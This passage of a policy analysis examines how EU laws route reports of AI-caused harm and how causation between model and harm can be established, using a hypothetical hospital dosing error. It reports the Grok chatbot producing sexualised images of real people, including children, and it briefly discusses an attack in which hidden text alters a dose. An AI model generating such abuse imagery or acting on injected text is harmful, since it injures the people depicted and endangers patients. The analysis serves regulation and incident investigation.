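The Digital Services Act lets anyone notify a platform of illegal content, but those notices don't go to regulators. Regulators get their most useful information from the risk assessments that the largest platforms send to the Commission. If a platform builds another company's model into its service, its assessment should explain the resulting risks, possibly before anyone suffers harm.

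In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, could ask the Grok chatbot to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites a count of at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children. On 26 January 2026, the Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions, and whether it should have sent a special risk report before launching them (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The investigation was still open in early December.

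Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. One of them classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that all three versions of Grok are either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed them. She has not yet published the full study. The Commission has not reached a decision, so X may still persuade the Commission that the law required less.

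X and Grok's developer, xAI, are under common ownership, so distance between the companies cannot explain the omission. Nobody had to work out which model had produced the images. X chose what its reports covered, and the Commission had to open an investigation to examine that choice. A platform with no connection to the model's developer would have even less reason to write about the model in detail.

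The Commission can also question companies that distribute other people's AI tools. When the AI Act's ban on "nudifier" tools took effect in December, the Commission sent DSA requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, according to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*. An app store knows who developed each app, and the developer knows which model it uses. The Commission could identify the model provider by asking the store and then the developer, but it would have to do so one app at a time.

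### Why the AI Act leaves some reports to other regulators

The AI Act avoids some double reporting by leaving reports of harm to other laws. Under Article 73(9), it requires providers of Annex III high-risk systems to report only breaches of fundamental-rights law if another EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties on them. Makers of medical devices also have to report only these breaches under the Act.

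The European Commission's draft guidance applies this rule to energy, water and transport, which already report disruptions under NIS2 and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive (a law on protecting essential services that sets a 24-hour deadline). Suppose an AI system decides which districts lose electricity during a shortage. If it systematically cuts off poor neighbourhoods, its provider reports discrimination under the AI Act. If it causes a blackout, the report goes to the regulators for cybersecurity or essential services. Those regulators may know a lot about the power station but nothing about the model, and the AI Act gives them no clear duty to inform the AI Office.

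The draft treats finance similarly, with DORA as the equivalent law. However, its condition is that the AI systems are "financial entities", which presumably refers to their providers. A software firm that sells a credit-scoring tool to banks is usually not a financial company and has no duty to report under DORA. Under the Act's wording, the exemption should not cover that firm, which would still have to report every kind of serious incident under Article 73.

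The exemption also does not apply to the model provider. Article 55(1)(c) contains no equivalent limit, so a provider that learned of its model's part in a blackout would have to tell the AI Office even if the operator had already reported the blackout elsewhere.

The draft makes one useful connection between the laws. When the provider of a high-risk system learns that its system caused a severe disruption that a customer has reported under NIS2, the provider should treat the event as a serious incident under the AI Act if the disruption is irreversible. The customer's report to a cybersecurity authority can thus prompt the system's provider to act, but the draft does not extend this connection to the model provider.

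Manufacturers of lifts and toys may also have to report the same incident under both the AI Act and their product rules. According to Orrick, the Commission's July guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act notes an overlap with the AI Act but leaves the details to possible later guidance.

### One entry point, so far without the AI Act

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single EU entry point for incident reports, which ENISA would run. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package separate from the 2026 amendment of the AI Act. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* describes the principle as "report once, share many", meaning that a company would file one report and the system would send it to the recipients named in each law.

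Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* lists the affected laws as NIS2, the GDPR, DORA, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, the EU's electronic identification rules and the Cyber Resilience Act. The AI Act is not on the list, and Telefónica's *Regulatory Simplification* describes AI incident reporting as "not yet included".

By spring 2026 the proposal was still before the Parliament and the Council. The Parliament's committees on industry and civil liberties share responsibility for it, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. In the Council, six governments, including those of France and Germany, submitted a joint paper on the entry point in March. Under new details from the Commission and ENISA, companies would keep their direct ties with national regulators and member states would have a formal role in the design,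 according to *EU Commission sets out details for single-entry cyber incident reporting platform* (Tar and Bertuzzi, 2026).

DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026) asks lawmakers to add the AI Act. The trade association for technology companies also wants one template for all reports and a common deadline of about 72 hours, counted from when a company confirms the incident. For AI Act reports, 72 hours would be shorter than the ten days now allowed for a death but longer than the two days allowed for critical infrastructure. Waiting for confirmation could cancel the time saved on reports of deaths, because confirming that the model caused the error in the hospital example might take months.

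Adding the AI Act to the portal would not be enough to inform model providers. If the hospital filed a NIS2 report, the portal would still send it only to the authorities that NIS2 names. Lawmakers would also have to make the AI Office a recipient of any report involving a general-purpose model, and the common template would need a field for the model's name. The hospital could leave the field blank at first and fill it in after asking the software firm.

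### What each regulator would know about the hospital death

The table compares the accidental wrong dose with the attack in which hidden text changes the dose. Its entries are interpretations of the laws, and national authorities could decide differently.

| Law | Accidental wrong dose | Dose changed by an attacker | What the recipient would learn about the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Probably no report | Hospital reports | Its name, if the hospital knows it |
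| GDPR breach notice | Probably no notice | Hospital probably notifies | Its name, if the hospital mentions it |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | No report | Software firm reports, if its product is installed at the hospital | Perhaps that the flaw involves an AI component |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 13(6), from December 2027 | Probably no report | Firm reports to the model's maker, if the model is an installed component and has the flaw | The maker learns of the flaw, but perhaps not of the death |
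| DORA and DSA | No report | No report | Nothing |
| Medical device rules, if the assistant is a device | Software firm reports | Software firm probably reports | Its name, if the firm gives it |

The medical device rules cover the accidental error better than the other laws because they count malfunctions and inadequate information from the manufacturer as incidents. The firm would have ten days to report the death to the national authority. The authority would have good reason to ask which model wrote the letter. But since the firm doesn't have to report the death under the AI Act, the authority might not pass the answer to the AI Office.

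## How to establish that the model contributed to the harm

A report can name the model even if the model had nothing to do with the death. The letter assistant contains other software, and a doctor or nurse should have checked what it wrote. If the error came from somewhere else, the model provider may have nothing to correct or report.

### How certain a company has to be

The definition of a serious incident covers harm to which an AI system leads "directly or indirectly", but the standard of proof is in the reporting rules. Article 73 requires a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, while under the Code of Practice a suspicion "with reasonable likelihood" is enough. Neither text defines "reasonable likelihood" as a numerical probability.

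The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 treats an incident or malfunction as a cause of harm if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it. The draft also accepts a weaker link, in which the harm was "reasonably likely respectively more probable not to have occurred" without it. This awkward wording seems to combine two thresholds. "More probable" suggests a chance above 50%, while "reasonably likely" could mean less.

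The draft gives four examples of indirect causation:

- a system misreads a medical image, and a physician then makes a wrong diagnosis or treatment decision;
- a credit-scoring system wrongly marks someone as unreliable, and the lender refuses the loan;
- a system classes a patient as low risk, and a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find;
- a recruitment system discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only the rest.

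In each case somebody relies on the system's output before the harm occurs, so a doctor's signature on the letter would not break the causal chain. But the draft excludes incidents that result from "unexpected errors by the system-users", and the software firm could argue that signing a letter unread is such an error. That is harder to argue if the assistant drafts 200 letters a day for one doctor to approve, because hurried approval is then easy to foresee.

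The draft refers model providers to the Code, which does not define causation, so this test is only guidance for them. It is also hard to apply to harm that builds up slowly. For psychological harm from chatbots, Gomez and colleagues could not determine for any single conversation whether the harm would have occurred without the AI.

### Which part produced the error

Suppose the assistant in the hospital example also looks up each medicine in a drug database. The wrong dose could then come from any of the parts in this table.

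| Part | How it could cause the wrong dose | What to change in a test | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Misplaces a decimal point | Use another model or version | Model provider, or the firm if it downloaded the weights |
| Fine-tuning | The training letters followed old dosing rules | Use the model as it was before fine-tuning | Whoever fine-tuned it |
| System prompt | Tells the model to round to whole milligrams | Remove the instruction | Software firm |
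| Retrieved documents | Include an outdated guideline | Supply the current one | Software firm or hospital |
| Tools | The drug database lists the wrong tablet strength | Correct the entry | Software firm or database supplier |
| Interface | The letter template drops the decimal point | Print the same answer with a corrected template | Software firm |
| Human check | The doctor approves the letter unread | Show the letter to other doctors | Hospital |

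Blaming the model by default would often be wrong. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), a survey, cites research in which poor coordination and flawed system design did as much damage as individual model errors. It adds that the effects of an early bad decision may become visible only many steps later, so the component that printed the wrong dose may not have caused the error.

### Replay testing

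The most direct way to find the cause is to run the recorded request again and change one part at a time:

1. Restore the doctor's note, the firm's instructions, the database's answer and the version of every part as they were when the assistant wrote the letter.
2. Run the request many times without changing anything, and count the letters with a harmful dose.
3. Change one part, leave the rest alone, and run the request the same number of times.
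4. Compare the counts.

The unchanged runs matter because a model's answers vary. If the original set-up produces the wrong dose in 9% of reruns, a single rerun will probably give the right dose.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, used the same kind of control to test how well AI models diagnose other agents' mistakes. They simulated the back office of an online shop, where agents issued refunds and handled recalls. After a failed run, they restored the situation before a chosen step, replaced one action and let the agent continue. They did this five times and compared the results with five runs that repeated the original action. When they repeated the original action at a random step, the agent still succeeded 27.7% of the time. An investigator who changed that step without running a control could have credited the change with those successes.

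Replay testing needs a log, fixed versions and enough runs, and different companies hold the log and the model versions. The firm, or perhaps the hospital, may have kept the log. The model provider or cloud platform controls which model versions remain available. If the version that wrote the letter has been retired, the provider may be the only company still able to run it. A firm that downloaded an open-weight model can keep the exact file, so these models may be the easiest to test, even though their providers are the hardest to reach.

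Smaller differences in error rates take more runs to detect. Suppose the true error rates are 9% with the original model and 6% with another. With 100 runs each, the other model would make at least as many errors as the original about one time in four, by chance. With 1,000 runs each, that would happen less than 1% of the time. Generating a thousand short letters is quick, but an agent's task may take hours. According to *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), rerunning a whole task is expensive and hard to interpret, because later steps may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change. Its method instead edits the model's input at one decision point.

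Even a careful copy may not behave like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 intermediate states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, then compared restored copies with the live run. The copies diverged in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved data had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and every copy matched once the researchers saved that too.

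This experiment used a fixed program, not an AI model, and the final result of the task never changed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that exact replay may be impossible for models that run on a provider's servers. An investigator who counts wrong doses over many letters does not need each rerun to match the original word for word, but does need the error rate to stay the same, and should check that it does.

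The firm should also run the tests on a copy. Article 73(6) forbids the maker of a high-risk system, before it has informed the authorities, to alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft guidance mentions software updates, configuration changes and modified log files. Correcting the database before investigating could destroy the evidence.

### When the shares add up to more than 100%

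In an invented test for the hospital, the firm runs the recorded request 1,000 times with each set-up.

| Set-up | Letters with a wrong dose | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 (9%) | – |
| Corrected drug database | 5 (0.5%) | 94% |
| Another model | 60 (6%) | 33% |
| Both changes | 4 (0.4%) | 96% |

Correcting the database removes 85 of the 90 errors (94%), and changing the model removes 30 (33%). These add up to 115 because some errors need both causes, so either change alone removes them. There are at least 25 such errors. In these cases, the database supplied a wrong tablet strength and this model relied on it, whereas the other model would have detected that it contradicted the doctor's note.

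An engineer who wants shares that add up to 100% can average each change's effect over the two possible orders. If the firm corrects the database first, the correction removes 85 errors and the new model removes one more. If it changes the model first, the new model removes 30 and the correction removes another 56. On average, the database accounts for 70.5 of the 86 errors removed (82%) and the model for 15.5 (18%). Mathematicians call these averages Shapley values. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses them to divide responsibility among the steps of an agent's run, although Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that its only validation is on synthetic examples.

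The law doesn't require anyone to work out what share of the errors each component caused. Under the draft guidance, something counts as a cause if the harm would not have occurred without it, and a harm can have more than one such cause. The model provider therefore cannot rule out its model as a cause by showing that the database accounts for 94% of the errors.

Whether 33% is enough depends on the threshold. If the threshold is that the harm would more likely than not have been avoided, the database easily meets it, but on this evidence the model does not. If a reasonable likelihood is enough, a one-in-three chance seems hard to dismiss, particularly for a report that requires only a suspicion.

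The 33% is also a minimum, because the other model's 60 errors may not be the same ones. If it ignored the faulty database entry but misread the doctor's note, it might have avoided most of the original model's mistakes while making others. Reading the other model's incorrect letters would help to settle this. If they repeat the wrong tablet strength, 33% is probably about right, and if they contain a different mistake, the true figure is higher.

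A comparison with another model may also be too strict a test. It shows whether a competitor's model would have done better, but the Code's criterion is whether this model's involvement led to the death. Taken literally, that criterion would make the model a cause of every wrong letter it wrote, even one in which it copied a doctor's mistake. It would be more sensible to use the draft guidance's description of a malfunction, which is a system's failure to perform as intended or as its provider has stated. A model that copies 5 mg from a note that says 5 mg has performed as intended, but one that receives 0.5 mg from the doctor and a conflicting figure from the database, and writes 5 mg without a warning, arguably has not.

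The provider can file its first report before doing any of this testing and include the replay results later in its root cause analysis.

### How well log analysis finds the cause

Replay takes effort, so a company may prefer to give the log to an AI model and ask what went wrong. Researchers have tested this mainly on agents that failed at office, coding or web tasks. In the first benchmark, *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in 14.2%. *AgenTracer* found that leading reasoning models were generally less than 10% accurate, and that a small model trained on replayed failures did better.

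Accuracy depends strongly on what the log contains. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs, including each component's inputs and outputs, the tool calls, the configuration and the system's design. They then removed some of this information and compared the results.

| What the investigating AI had | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
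| Full log | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full log and the ability to rerun the system | 66.7% | 33.3% |

For all three rows, the investigating AI also had the correct answer to the task, as the hospital would know the correct dose. Human experts didn't fully agree on the causes either when they first judged them independently. Their agreement score was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement.

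The finding about full logs may matter more to the hospital than the accuracy figures. A model provider may have the request and the answer but not the database's records or the design of the firm's software. A hospital that has only the finished letter is close to the case in the first row.

Some published scores are also less impressive than they look. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that, in the benchmarks it examined, a rule that always blames the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time without reading the log. In the paper's own set of 596 failures, replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 (11.1%). Most of the others were omissions, where the agent stopped before finishing. An investigator would face a similar difficulty if the letter had left out a warning, because there would be no single wrong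 action to replace.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found another shortcut. Some benchmarks insert an error into an agent's run, which leaves traces in the text that a tool can detect. On one of them, a simple word-based classifier that read each step in isolation found every inserted error, while GPT-4.1, an older general-purpose model, found 58.8%. On naturally occurring failures in another benchmark, a similar classifier was 20% accurate and GPT-4.1 was 54.5% accurate. A tool that a vendor has tested only on inserted errors may therefore do much worse on a real incident.

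Newer models are better, but still unreliable. In Canale and Soulis's test, the best of 13 current models raised the agents' success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the control, and 5 of the 62 failures could not be repaired by any model. Agreement between models was also an unreliable guide, since GPT-6 Astra most often chose the same step as the other models but ranked only eighth at repairing the failures.

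These studies measure failed tasks, not injuries, and they try to identify the faulty step or component but not the company that supplied it. A letter written with one database lookup should be easier to investigate than an agent's run of 60 steps. Still, an AI model's opinion on a log is better treated as a list of possible causes to test by replay than as a finding. It could justify a report under the Code, but not a confident statement that the model under investigation did or did not contribute to the harm.

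### The new Product Liability Directive

The patient's family may raise the same question of causation in court. The Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software.

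The new directive counts software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. The software firm is the manufacturer of the letter assistant. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the manufacturer integrated the component and it made the product defective. A component can be intangible, and can be a digital service that the product needs to work. A model behind an API could therefore be a component under the directive, although it probably is not one under the Cyber Resilience Act. No court has decided this yet.

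If both companies are liable, the family can claim the full amount from either. The doctor's failure to check the letter would not reduce what a manufacturer owes the family. The model provider has a defence if the defect lies in the design of the firm's product, and the replay result for the drug database would help the provider argue this. Free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. In the earlier example, the hobbyist who compressed a model and gave it away would probably owe nothing, but the firm that built it into a paid product could be liable.

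The family must prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If they present enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order a company they are suing to disclose relevant evidence it has, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity still makes the proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect or a causal link once the family shows that it is likely. The directive's recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity. The company can then try to rebut the presumption, for instance with replay results.

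Under these rules, the software firm has good reason to keep its logs, since it would struggle to rebut a presumption without them. It also has reason to contact the model provider early and ask it to preserve its copy of the request, because the firm may be able to recover some of the compensation from the provider if the model contributed to the harm. The contracts weaken this incentive, since an indemnity clause may require the firm to pay the provider's share as well.

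On the other hand, a court could order the firm to hand over a replay report as well as its incident notice. A firm that writes "our database gave the wrong strength" gives the family evidence for its claim. The Code's recital that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing does not bind a court, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's note, leaves open whether the principle will hold in practice. The directive does not reduce liability for companies that report promptly or penalise those that tell nobody.

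The Product Liability Directive gives some protection to companies that correct a fault. A court may take a recall or other safety measure into account, but under the recitals the measure does not by itself create a presumption of a defect. A product is also not defective merely because a better version appeared later. The firm can therefore correct the assistant without conceding that it was defective.

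The directive probably does more to encourage companies to keep evidence than to report incidents. A cautious lawyer might advise the firm to save the log, correct the database and write to the model provider only after the family sues. The family generally has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the harm, the defect and the company responsible. By then, the provider might have retired the model version that generated the letter.
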